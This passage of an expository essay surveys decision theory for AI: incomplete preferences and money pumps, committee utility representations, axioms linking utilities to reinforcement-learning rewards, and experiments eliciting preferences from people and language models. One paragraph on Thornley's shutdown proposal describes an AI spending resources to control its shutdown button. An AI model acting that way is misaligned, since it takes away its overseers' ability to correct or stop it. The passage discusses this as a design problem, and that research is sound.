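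The album's owner also gives up less by relying on the past than Machina's agent does, because she uses it only to choose between options that she doesn't rank, whereas he lets a past risk override what he would otherwise prefer. But she has to remember every option that a later offer might resemble, so an agent as forgetful as the driver couldn't follow the rule. A commenter asked Thornley to account for how much memory this takes and to consider whether the agent could put that memory to better use.

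The other weak point is the assumption that the agent knows which offers are coming. An owner who doesn't know may keep trading until everything left is worse than what she gave up. Thornley attributes such losses to what the agent knows rather than to its preferences, since agents with complete preferences also suffer them. He later became less sure that predictions of advanced AI's behaviour should assume such foreknowledge.

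Another objection in the thread is that an agent with gaps in its preferences that remembers its past choices will behave like an agent with complete preferences. After giving up the egg for the album, the owner acts as if she preferred the album to the egg less a dollar. Thornley agrees, but notes that she may still take or refuse the egg with an extra dollar, so part of the gap remains. After enough varied choices, she would have to act as if her preferences were complete, but depending on the details, this could take a very long time or never happen.

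Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers who had made the coherence argument, replied that he cared about whether agents are dominated, not about whether a utility function can represent them. He asked for a concrete example of a powerful system that steers the future, doesn't act like an expected utility maximizer, and isn't dominated. Without one, he thought, Thornley's case was no better than pointing to a rock, which can't lose anything it wants because it wants nothing. Thornley answered that a rock could count as indifferent among all options, which would make its preferences complete, and described an agent with options A, A-minus and B. Yudkowsky asked what that agent would do in response to particular inputs. The example of the egg's owner shows that a small case exists, but not that a highly capable system would have any use for gaps in its preferences.

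### Committees of utility functions

In 1962, Robert Aumann dropped completeness and showed that, under suitable versions of the other axioms, there is still a utility function that gives L a higher expected value than M whenever the agent prefers L to M. But a higher expected value no longer implies a preference, because the function also ranks options that the agent doesn't. Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, even as a standard for rational choice.

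Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok later avoided this loss of information by using a set U of utility functions. The agent finds L at least as good as M exactly when

E[u(L)] ≥ E[u(M)] for every u in U.

The functions are like members of a committee who must all agree. Two functions are enough to describe the egg's owner. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Option | First member | Second member |
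|---|---|---|
| Egg | 1000 | 600 |
| Egg less $1 | 999 | 599 |
| Album | 600 | 1000 |
| $700 in cash | 700 | 700 |

Both members prefer the egg to the egg less a dollar, but they disagree about the album. The average of their utilities is a utility function of Aumann's kind. It assigns 800 to the egg, 799 to the egg less a dollar and 800 to the album, so it respects her preference for the egg over the egg less a dollar. But it also ranks the album above the egg less a dollar, and she doesn't rank those two.

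The committee satisfies independence, because each member ranks lotteries by expected utility. It can also prefer a lottery over two prizes to an option that it doesn't rank below either of them. The owner can't rank $700 against the egg or the album, but she prefers a coin toss between the two to $700, because the toss is worth 800 to both members.

Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, does the same for unknown odds by dropping completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's axioms. This gives a set of expected utilities in which the value of a prize can depend on the state of the world, as money was worth more to the farmer in a drought. At least one member must combine a probability distribution with a utility function that is the same in every state. Nau has to strengthen another axiom to ensure that every member has this form.

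### What a committee gains by agreeing

The researcher John Wentworth modeled agents as committees in his post "Why Subagents?". His agent trades only when it strictly prefers what it would get, so each member can veto a swap. The first member vetoes the swap of the egg for the album, so the owner never loses a dollar.

But this rule can make her miss out on money. Suppose that after she swaps the egg for the album, the dealer would take the album back and give her the egg plus $1. She refuses the first swap, so she keeps the egg but doesn't get the dollar. Thornley points out this problem with Wentworth's rule. His own rule doesn't solve it by itself, because she hasn't yet turned anything down when she decides to keep the egg. She also has to look ahead and reject any plan if another available plan gives her something she prefers.

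Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that an agent with incomplete preferences can gain by completing them. For example, suppose the committee has $700, and a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether the dealer offers it the egg or the album in exchange. The second member would veto the egg and the first would veto the album, so the committee would keep its $700 either way. If the members agree today to accept whatever he offers, each member's expected value is 800. Both therefore prefer the agreement, and when they carry it out, they act as if both prizes were better than $700. Hammond's group of two people could end up with something they both liked less than what they had passed up, and they would also have done better by agreeing in advance.

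The dispute matters for Thornley's approach to the shutdown problem, the problem of designing a capable AI that lets people turn it off. His Incomplete Preference Proposal relies on gaps in the AI's preferences. If the AI has no preference between shutting down and staying on, even when one option comes with a small bonus, it has less reason to spend resources on controlling the shutdown button. But if it could gain by forming a preference between the two, it might do so.

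In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen presents theorems about agents with gaps in their preferences and denies Wentworth and Lorell's claim that these gaps make agents follow strictly dominated strategies. The coin-toss example is consistent with Petersen's view. An agent that compares whole plans from the start will plan to accept whichever prize it is offered, because both committee members prefer that plan to keeping the cash. It can do this without ranking the egg against the album. If we represent the committee by a weighted average of its members' utilities, this plan is best for any weight on the first member between ¼ and ¾.

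A commenter on Petersen's post objected that his proposal only makes the agent complete its preferences at the first step instead of later. The objection has some mathematical support. If an agent knows the whole decision tree and can randomize, any plan that no other plan dominates is best for some weighted average of the members' utilities, so the agent's behaviour within that tree fits a single utility function. The agent can still use different weights in different trees, favouring the egg in one and the album in another, but it has less room to do so the more of its life it plans as a single tree.

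The agreement also depends on the members being able to bind themselves, because once the coin has landed and the dealer offers the egg, the second member would rather keep the cash. The committee therefore has to be resolute and stick to its earlier plan, so it too lets its past affect its choice.

### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) examines the prediction that AI systems at least roughly as capable as humans will act as if they maximize expected utility. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for the purpose of modelling these systems' behaviour. But he rejects the argument as a whole, in part because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a risk of some terrible outcome, whether the risk is 10%, 0.1% or any smaller number. The agent gets a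 lower risk in return, so it doesn't suffer a sure loss, though paying may look foolish.

Bales also doubts that developers, or competition between systems, would remove every exploitable preference. Company boards face strong competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three projects X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because few people can exploit the cycle or because voting has other advantages.

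An exploitable preference does harm only if the right series of offers comes up. An adversary would have to know about the preference and control the things the system wants to trade. Satisfying the axioms doesn't protect the system against fraud, threats or a trader who understands the stock market better. Checking that a large set of preferences is consistent also takes computing power and effort that could go into making the system better at something else.

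A system with cyclic preferences might have a reason to pass them on to a successor it trains. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It could give the successor transitive preferences by making it prefer A to C, but the successor might then use resources to get A instead of C, even though the original system prefers C.

Bales therefore predicts only that pressure to be competent will probably push advanced systems closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they often face or where others are likely to exploit them. An AI could then be hard for humans to money-pump and still have gaps or cycles in its preferences in other situations.

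Even if a system's behaviour fit expected utility perfectly, that alone would predict little, because any behaviour fits if we describe the outcomes finely enough, as with the cycle of tea, coffee and milk. To predict what a system will do next, we need to know which outcomes it distinguishes and how much it values them. Bales suggests looking at current training methods, if future systems descend from them, and at reasons to expect that capable systems will have fairly simple utility functions.

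## A reinforcement learning agent and its reward

Bales suggests looking at training methods. One such method is reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. The designers of a breakfast robot might give it a reward of 1 for each cup it serves and −5 for each cup it breaks. They express what they want through these numbers, without ranking lotteries, so it isn't obvious that the VNM axioms apply to such an agent.

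At each step, the agent is in a state, which contains everything the model includes about the agent's situation. The agent takes an action, which leads to a new state that may depend partly on chance. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. If the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action, and each step has a reward, the model is a Markov decision process (MDP). The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Designers often multiply each reward by a constant discount factor γ below 1 once for each step of delay, as in Strotz's harmony case.

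In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all our goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if the hypothesis were true and intelligence were the ability to compute how to achieve goals, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

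### One number for each trajectory

The VNM theorem applies unchanged to this setting if the outcomes are trajectories. Suppose the robot serves a customer tea or coffee on Monday, and tea or coffee on Tuesday. There are four possible trajectories. If the customer's preferences over lotteries on them satisfy the axioms, each trajectory has a utility.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, note that this treats every trajectory as a separate item. The utilities of tea–tea and tea–coffee need not be related, although both trajectories begin with tea on Monday. Over 30 days there are more than a billion trajectories, each with its own utility, and no utility is assigned to a single day. The best drink on the last day may depend on the drinks chosen on all 29 days before it.

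Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument about the left and right shoes doesn't apply here because every step of a trajectory happens, so Monday's tea can make Tuesday's tea better or worse.

We can always turn utilities into rewards by defining each step's reward as the change that step makes to the utility of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues observe that this makes the reward hypothesis trivially true for anyone who satisfies the four axioms. But calculating each reward then requires remembering the entire history. It is harder to find out when a reward can depend on the latest step alone.

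### Comparing futures without the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add one axiom, memorylessness. Let τ be a trajectory that ends in some state, let L and M be lotteries over what happens from that state on, and let τ·L be τ followed by L. Then

τ·L ≽ τ·M exactly when L ≽ M.

The agent can therefore ignore how it reached a state when it compares what might come next. From this and the VNM axioms, they prove that every step has a reward r and a positive multiplier m such that

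u(step, then rest) = r + m × u(rest).

To see why, we can set the utility of the empty trajectory, in which nothing happens, to 0. Each lottery L that could follow a given step has a utility by itself, u(L), and a utility when it comes after the step, u(step, then L). Both are probability-weighted averages, and by memorylessness both rank the lotteries in the same order. The VNM theorem implies that two such functions can differ only by a positive affine transformation, so u(step, then L) = r + m × u(L). If nothing follows the step, u(L) is 0, so r is the utility of the step alone.

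This is the link that was missing between Ulysses' utilities in the harbour and at the island.

If r = 1, m = 0.5 and the rest of the trajectory is worth 4, the whole trajectory is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. If the rest were worth 6, the whole would be worth 4. The step halves the difference in value between the two continuations but keeps their order. A cold on the first day of a holiday might work this way, because it is unpleasant in itself and halves the enjoyment of every later day.

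Three consecutive steps are worth r₁ + m₁r₂ + m₁m₂r₃. If these totals converge as trajectories get longer, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state.

### When rewards simply add up

Sutton's hypothesis is about plain sums, where every multiplier is 1, and memorylessness doesn't guarantee this. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh obtain plain sums from a stronger axiom called additivity. It applies when two lotteries each have a branch with the same probability and the same first steps. Replacing those steps with the same new ones in both lotteries must not change which lottery the agent prefers, even if the remaining branches differ.

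We can apply this to the step with r = 1 and a continuation worth 4. Consider two coin tosses:

- heads gives the step and then the continuation, and tails gives nothing;
- heads gives the step alone, and tails gives the continuation alone.

Without the step, each toss would offer an even chance of the continuation or nothing, so the agent would be indifferent. By additivity, it must still be indifferent when the step is added before the outcome on heads. The agent values the tosses at ½(1 + 4m) and ½(1 + 4), which are equal only if m = 1. If m = 0.5, the values are 1.5 and 2.5.

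Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that additivity is hard to interpret. They suggest checking one of its consequences, that an agent can improve one part of a trajectory without knowing anything about the others. Plain sums can still produce constant discounting if the process has a chance of ending at each step. For example, a 10% chance of ending after every step has the same effect as γ = 0.9.

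They also describe a still stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, under which only the starting and final states matter. The utility of a trajectory is then φ(final state) − φ(starting state) for some function φ. This suits chess, where it doesn't matter how a player reached the win, but not gymnastics, where the routine itself is judged.

### The same drink on both days

Suppose the customer wants the same drink on both days and doesn't care which. Tea–tea and coffee–coffee have utility 1, and the other two trajectories have utility 0. Ranking lotteries by expected utility then satisfies all four VNM axioms.

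But if the state on Tuesday morning records only that it is Tuesday, the customer violates memorylessness, and no rewards for single steps can represent this preference. On Tuesday, the reward for tea would have to be higher than the reward for coffee if the customer drank tea on Monday, and lower if the customer drank coffee. Tuesday's rewards can't meet both conditions because they are the same whichever drink the customer had on Monday. A positive multiplier on Monday's step doesn't help, because it can't reverse the order of Tuesday's rewards.

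The problem disappears if the state also records Monday's drink. The robot then gets a reward of 1 on Tuesday for repeating the drink and 0 otherwise. "Tuesday after tea" and "Tuesday after coffee" are now different states, and memorylessness applies only to futures that begin in the same state. A richer description makes the preferences fit the theory, as it does when fairness or regret is written into an outcome, but here we can measure how much memory it requires. The robot needs to remember only one drink for a customer who wants the same drink all week, but every menu it has served for a customer who never wants to repeat a weekly menu.

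*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives a general method for building such states. Two histories belong to the same state if they end in the same physical situation and lead to the same preferences about what to do next. There may be infinitely many of these states even if the environment has only a few.

Agents with unusual preferences over their total reward also need larger states. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses an action that gives a reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it should choose the action that gives the other reward, so that the total is always 1. To do this, it must know the first reward. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) studies agents that keep track of their accumulated reward, which it calls stock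 augmentation. Abel and Ho (2026) note in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that this allows goals such as keeping the total within a certain range.

Other recent theories make preferences depend on the past. In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the agent ranks plans together with a summary of its history. A fixed rule updates the summary after each step, and dynamic consistency is one of the axioms. By contrast, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a human evaluator one number for each whole trajectory and doesn't assume that this number divides into rewards. This avoids the extra axioms but again requires the billion separate numbers.

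### Ranking policies instead of trajectories

Pitis defined preferences over prospects because he thought trajectories were the wrong thing to rank. A prospect combines a starting state with a policy to follow from there, and all its uncertainty is still unresolved, as in a temporal lottery. To see the problem with trajectories, suppose a robot carries a tray along the edge of a staircase and doesn't fall. Someone who sees only this trajectory has to decide whether to count the risk, and can't tell what the robot would have done if it had slipped.

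Pitis applies the four VNM axioms to lotteries over prospects and adds three more:

- if two policies produce the same behaviour from a state, the agent is indifferent between them there;
- the agent ranks its plans for the next state the same way before and after it takes an action;
- following a policy for more and more steps before switching to another brings the value closer and closer to that of following it forever.

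Under these axioms, value is again a reward plus a multiplier times the expected value of what comes next. The reward and the multiplier can both vary with the state and action. The multiplier can be greater than 1, as long as the distant future eventually counts for less.

In the main example, someone walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. She values the low path at 100, the middle path at 0 and the high path at 50, and she can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Pitis also gives her values for four plans that involve jumping. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit her values for the high path and the jumping plans imply values of −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one, which reverses their order. The same problem arises for every fixed factor from 0 up to 1, yet her values satisfy all seven axioms.

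Some earlier theorists had argued that a multiplier can't exceed 1, because repeating a step with a larger multiplier before a valuable trajectory would raise the trajectory's value without limit. Pitis replies that many of these repetitions are impossible. A chess program has no reason to evaluate a game in which White makes the same opening pawn move every turn. It is sensible not to rank things that can't happen, but the theorem still requires a ranking of prospects from different starting states, and a real agent only chooses among prospects that begin in its current state. Pitis imagines someone choosing before she knows which state she will be in, and concedes that such preferences are hard to measure.

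Designers who prefer a fixed discount factor can still find rewards that rank the best policy first and give it the correct value. But these rewards may rank the other policies incorrectly. This is a serious drawback for an agent that never finds the best policy and has to choose among the others.

### An agent that sees only observations

A robot with a camera can't see whether a cup has fallen behind a closed door. Bowling and colleagues therefore replace states with histories of observations and actions. They also define goals without reference to any particular environment. The environment determines only which histories are possible. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point on, the agent always likes the first policy's probability distribution over histories at least as much as the second's.

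Their extra axiom, temporal γ-indifference, gives every step t a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1. For any two lotteries A and B over what follows, the agent must be indifferent between

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise.

In terms of utility, the step multiplies the difference between A and B by γ(t). For example, if the step has r = 1 and m = 0.5, and A is worth 4 and B is worth 0, then t·A is worth 3 and t·B is worth 1. The first lottery is worth ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 0 = 2, and the second is worth ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 = 2.

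Bowling and colleagues prove that an agent satisfies this axiom and the four VNM axioms exactly when a reward and a discount for the latest step can represent its preferences. The new axiom is equivalent to additivity if the discount γ(t) is always 1, and to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any non-negative number.

The agent may still need a good memory to act well. The gambler with two slot machines needs one even though her reward depends only on her latest pull. A policy in this theory can use the whole history, which the absent-minded driver could not do.

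Some goals concern things the agent never observes. If the designer cares about the cup behind the door, a reward calculated from the robot's camera can't express that goal. Bowling and colleagues therefore treat the designer as separate from the agent, with her own observations and preferences. She sends the robot a reward based on what she sees, and the same axioms then apply to her histories instead of the robot's.

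### What each kind of objective can express

Abel and Ho compare rewards to the words of a language. Like a utility of 7, a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions have the same meaning if they lead to the same preferences over policies. Suppose a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours also rewards herself for every minute she improves on the previous day. If she loses nothing for slowing down, she can earn the most by alternating slow and fast days. But if she loses as much for slowing down as she gains for speeding up, the extra rewards add up to her overall improvement, so alternating gains her nothing.

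Abel and others had earlier looked for goals that no reward can express. They divided policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones and required every acceptable policy to earn more than every unacceptable one. In one of their counterexamples, a policy is acceptable only if it takes different actions in two states. No reward can express this goal. In the drinks example, tea–coffee and coffee–tea together earn the same total reward as tea–tea and coffee–coffee together, so the first two can't each earn more than both of the last two.

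Another counterexample involves two policies that differ only in a state they never reach. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a failure of rewards, because the policies produce the same histories and nobody who cares about histories would prefer one to the other.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) makes the broadest comparison so far, covering 17 ways of stating an objective. One way can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The table shows five of the 17, with some examples adapted to the cases here.

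| Objective | How it ranks policies | Something it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards | Expected discounted sum of rewards for single steps | Serve the same drink on both days |
| Reward machines | The same, but a small finite memory determines which rewards apply | Never press a button, where all policies that eventually press it are equally bad |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a true-or-false statement about the trajectory holds | Rank three certain trajectories as best, middle and worst |
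| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the very long run | Do well on the first day, if all later days are the same |
| Any function of the trajectory | Expected utility of the trajectory | Reach a 50% chance of success, with no benefit from a higher chance |

A reward machine can express the same-drink goal by remembering Monday's drink, and temporal logic can express it as "tea on both days or coffee on both days". The last row applies the VNM theorem to trajectories. It also covers the same-drink goal, but it excludes the 50% target because that target violates independence. Under that target, a 60% chance and a 50% chance are equally good. Mixing each half and half with a 40% chance gives 50% and 45%, and only the 50% chance meets the target.

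Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can efficiently optimize the most expressive objectives in general. They consider only constant discount factors and policies that depend on the current state, so their negative results for Markov rewards don't automatically apply to the variable discounts used by Pitis and by Bowling and colleagues.

### Safety before reward

Designers who want a robot to put safety first could tell it to maximize deliveries while keeping expected damage at or below 1 unit, but this rule violates independence. Suppose plan A makes 2 deliveries and causes 1 unit of damage, while plan B makes 5 deliveries and causes 2 units. Plan B breaks the limit, so A ranks higher. If a coin toss decides between the chosen plan and doing nothing, A averages 1 delivery and 0.5 units of damage, and B averages 2.5 deliveries and 1 unit. Both are now within the limit, so B ranks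 higher because it makes more deliveries.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, keep independence and drop continuity. They assume that some outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. In their example, the agent first compares the probability of staying safe, and compares expected reward only if those probabilities are equal. Adding memorylessness turns each reward into a list of numbers in order of priority and each multiplier into a matrix. They show that the best policies keep many convenient properties of ordinary MDPs, unlike the best policies for objectives that limit expected damage.

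An agent with these preferences would give up any amount of reward for the smallest reduction in risk, so if almost every action changes the risk slightly, the reward will hardly ever affect what the agent does.

A different restriction allows for agents that choose at random. An agent that gets a bonus for varying its actions may prefer a mixture of two plans to either plan alone, as the gambler did when thinking took effort. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to chance that comes from the environment, where nature picks a fixed plan before the agent starts. The axiom doesn't cover the agent's own randomizing, so the agent can value it without violating the axiom. The paper combines this restricted axiom with dynamic consistency to derive a reward and a discount that depend on the state and action, as Pitis did.

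### A utility function for any behaviour

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximizes expected utility if utility can depend on the whole history. We can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent does what it actually does, and 0 to all others. A robot that only twitches then maximizes expected utility. So does the candidate who paid the dean $60 for the contract she started with, if we say she wanted a history with three payments.

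The reward axioms don't remove this difficulty. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under a reward of +1 for each step that follows the policy and −1 for each step that doesn't. These rewards add up, so they satisfy memorylessness and additivity. The axioms do restrict how an agent ranks the policies it rejects, but an observer who sees only the agent's actions can't check that ranking.

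Shah's point undermines the argument that an advanced AI must pursue goals in the outside world because it would otherwise violate the axioms, since the twitching robot violates none of them. The theory is still useful to a designer who knows which trajectories she prefers and wants rewards that represent them. She has already decided what she wants, so the failure to find step-by-step rewards for having the same drink on both days is a substantive result for her.

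To predict behaviour, we have to restrict which utility functions we allow. One way is to let utility depend only on certain results. If the candidate cares only about her contract and her money, and prefers more money to less, no utility function can justify paying $60 to end up where she began. Path-obliviousness has the same effect for an agent that moves through states, since it gains nothing by returning to the state where it started. Path-obliviousness still allows a constant φ, which makes every action equally good, so we also have to assume that the agent cares about something.

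Another way is to keep the goal fixed while the environment changes. Suppose the robot's battery lasts for 100 twitches and recharging takes one step. A robot whose goal is to twitch as often as possible will stop to recharge, while one merely built to twitch will run down, so the claim that a robot maximizes twitches can now be false. A reward for sending the command to twitch, whether or not anything moves, would still fit the robot that never recharges. The goal therefore has to concern what happens and not just which action the agent chooses. Bowling and colleagues make the related objection that defining goals as policies leaves an intelligent agent with little to do except carry out the policy or restate it in another form.

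We can also prefer simple rewards. A robot with 20 on-off sensors can receive about a million different readings. A reward for following an arbitrary policy has to list the right action for each reading, so it is as long as the policy and doesn't help us predict what the robot will do on readings we haven't seen. The reward "one point per cup served" fits on one line and lets us make predictions for every reading. Abel and Ho remark that accounts of goals that begin with preferences have mostly left out the length of a goal's description.

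Pitis explains that such restrictions are needed because past behaviour reveals little about future behaviour without strong assumptions about the structure of preferences. But these assumptions can be wrong. For example, an observer who assumes that rewards are simple and don't depend on the past will watch the robot serve tea on two mornings and conclude that its customer likes tea.

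## Answers to hypothetical questions, from people and from language models

An observer who has seen the robot serve tea twice could ask the customer what she would want the day after being served coffee. Her answer is useful only if she would actually choose that way. Applying the VNM theorem depends heavily on such answers, because most of the choices it covers never arise. Economists have long put hypothetical choices to people, and AI researchers now put them to language models, which are programs trained to continue text.

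### Ten pairs of gambles

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave people a list of ten choices between a safe gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, both gambles had a 10% chance of the higher prize. That chance rose by ten percentage points with each choice, reaching 100% in the last.

Someone who cares only about average winnings picks the safe gamble four times and then switches, while someone whose utility is the square root of the prize switches after six. Neither would answer differently if every prize were 20 times as large, because that would multiply all of the first person's expected utilities by 20 and all of the second person's by √20, which leaves the ranking of the gambles unchanged.

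The 212 participants, mostly students, first made the ten choices for small cash prizes. Most then made them again with prizes 20, 50 or 90 times as large, and many did this twice, first hypothetically and then for cash. At 90 times the original stakes, the safe gamble paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9. To play for large cash prizes, people had to give up what they had won in the first round, and nobody declined. The table shows the average number of safe choices among people who faced both hypothetical and cash versions of the large prizes.

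| Size of large prizes | People | Small cash prizes | Large hypothetical prizes | Large cash prizes | Small cash prizes again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 93 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| 50 times | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

Larger hypothetical prizes hardly changed the answers, but larger cash prizes made people much more cautious. Of the 93 people in the first row, 44 were more cautious with cash than with hypothetical prizes, 42 were equally cautious and 7 were less cautious. At the highest stakes, six of the 18 people avoided the risky gamble whenever it had any chance of paying $9.

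None of this violates the axioms. Holt and Laury fitted the cash choices, allowing for some random error, with the utility function

U(x) = [1 − exp(−ax^(1−r))]/a,

where a = 0.029 and r = 0.269. Relative risk aversion, measured on the prize itself, is then r + a(1 − r)x^(1−r). This is about 0.30 for a prize of $2 and 1.21 for a prize of $180. The hypothetical answers show no such increase. An economist who relied on them would find a perfectly good utility function and use it to predict that people would take risks with $180 that they in fact avoid.

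The order of the rounds may explain part of the difference, since people always started with small prizes and saw the large cash prizes after the hypothetical ones. But when they returned to small cash prizes at the end, they chose much as they had at the start, so they had not simply become more cautious over time. Holt and Laury later published new data without order effects. Some researchers have found little or no difference between paid and unpaid answers, so the difference may depend on the task and the stakes.

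### Paying for one answer

In each cash round, Holt and Laury paid for only one of the ten choices, drawn at random. If they had paid for all ten, people could have used likely winnings from one choice to cover the risk in another. Paying for one choice prevents this and makes larger prizes affordable. But people may then treat the whole list as a single gamble, which Cubitt and colleagues had to avoid when they tested the common ratio effect.

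Suppose the Allais contestant, who counts disappointing results double, has to choose between $2400 in cash and a 33-in-34 chance of $2500. If this is the only question, he takes the cash, because the gamble is worth $2357 to him. Now suppose an experimenter also asks whether he wants $10 or $12, and tosses a coin to decide which answer to pay for. He can combine the $12 with either the cash or the gamble:

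- with the cash, he has a half chance of $2400 and a half chance of $12, which he values at (1200 + 12)/1.5, or $808.0;
- with the gamble, the same rule gives $808.9.

He therefore says he prefers the gamble. In the same kind of session, he would also choose Risky 2 over Safe 2. The experimenter would then see no violation of independence, although the contestant makes the Allais choices when he faces each question alone.

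Under random payment, a participant who satisfied independence and reduction would answer truthfully, because improving one answer would always improve the whole session. Charles Holt in 1986, and Edi Karni and Zvi Safra in 1987, pointed out that methods of this kind can fail when independence fails. Random payment therefore seems to assume the axiom that experimenters want to test.

Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, explain that it needs less than that. They represent a session as a table with one row per question. Random payment reveals a person's true preferences exactly when a better answer in one row makes the whole table better, whatever is in the other rows. Experimenters call this condition isolation. It resembles independence but applies only to the draw that picks the question. The contestant can satisfy it if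 he gives up reduction and treats each question as though the experimenter had already drawn it. He then asks for the cash, though he can still violate independence within a question.

Several papers have mistakenly claimed that random payment requires full expected utility. Li and colleagues trace this mistake to additional assumptions. Let the columns of the table stand for possible states of the world. Suppose that improving a column also always improves the whole table, that the person ranks every row by the same standard and every column by the same standard, and that all tables are available. Together with continuity and a complete, transitive ranking, these conditions imply expected utility. Someone who makes the choices Allais or Ellsberg described therefore violates at least one of these assumptions.

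Giving up isolation would affect experiments on unknown odds. Suppose one urn holds 50 white and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 white and black balls in unknown proportion. A woman who dislikes unknown odds answers two questions, and a coin toss decides which answer the experimenter pays for.

| Question | Unknown urn | Known urn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €101 if its ball is black | €100 if its ball is black |
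| 2 | €101 if its ball is white | €100 if its ball is white |

She would choose the known urn if she faced either question alone, so she chooses it twice if she treats the questions separately. But if she chooses the unknown urn both times, the coin gives her an even chance of €101 whatever the urn contains. If she considers the whole session, she does this, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that she does not mind unknown odds.

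Li and colleagues think isolation is usually the more plausible condition, because only one of the questions will count. The same argument, about mutually exclusive results, persuaded Samuelson to accept independence. To encourage isolation, they recommend steps such as drawing the paid question before the session starts and showing each question on its own screen. The evidence is mixed. Baillon, Halevy and Li showed in 2022 that people can hedge across questions, using a presentation that Li and colleagues consider especially likely to produce hedging. Two more recent experiments found no sign of it. Li and colleagues expect random payment to work well in general, partly because nobody can fully think through an entire session. Experimenters may therefore get truthful answers because people do not notice that the session as a whole is a gamble.

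### A utility function for a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500 imagined ones. They showed a model two descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders. The models dated from early 2025 or earlier and included OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024.

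Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, the researchers gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The model's probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)]/√[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model chooses the better outcome 76% of the time. The researchers looked for the values that best fitted the answers and checked how well they predicted other answers.

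The fit improved with model size. Larger models were also more decisive, and their answers contained fewer cycles. The probability of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for random answers.

Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model allowed to answer only "A" or "B" can't indicate that it is unable to rank two outcomes. Detecting such a gap in its preferences would require Thornley's test of slightly improving one outcome.

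They also tested expected utility directly. They added lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" to the options, fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's answers, and compared that utility with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The difference shrank as models got larger. The same was true when the model had to judge the probabilities itself, as when it compared a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by individual candidates.

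This test is stricter than the theorem. The traveller's utility for the mountains is 0.7 because she is indifferent between them and a 0.7 chance of the seaside. The models' utilities instead come from how often they choose one outcome over another. Suppose the traveller's choices between sure outcomes, measured this way, put the mountains halfway between home and the seaside. To pass the test, she would have to be indifferent between the mountains and an even gamble on the seaside and home. She prefers the mountains, so she would fail even though she satisfies all four axioms. Passing is therefore good evidence of consistency. But the average error can shrink while some errors remain systematic, as they would for a model that made the Allais choices.

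Mazeika and colleagues also looked at outcomes that lead to other outcomes. In 20 small decision problems, the larger the model, the more it valued a starting point by where it was likely to lead, as a reinforcement learning agent would. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

Researchers asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 paid one to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, which means its discount rate was higher for short delays than for long ones, so it discounted unevenly, as Strotz's planner did. This implies that GPT-4o would reverse some plans as time passed, but the answers don show it doing so because it answered every question from the same point in time.

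### Wording, order and format

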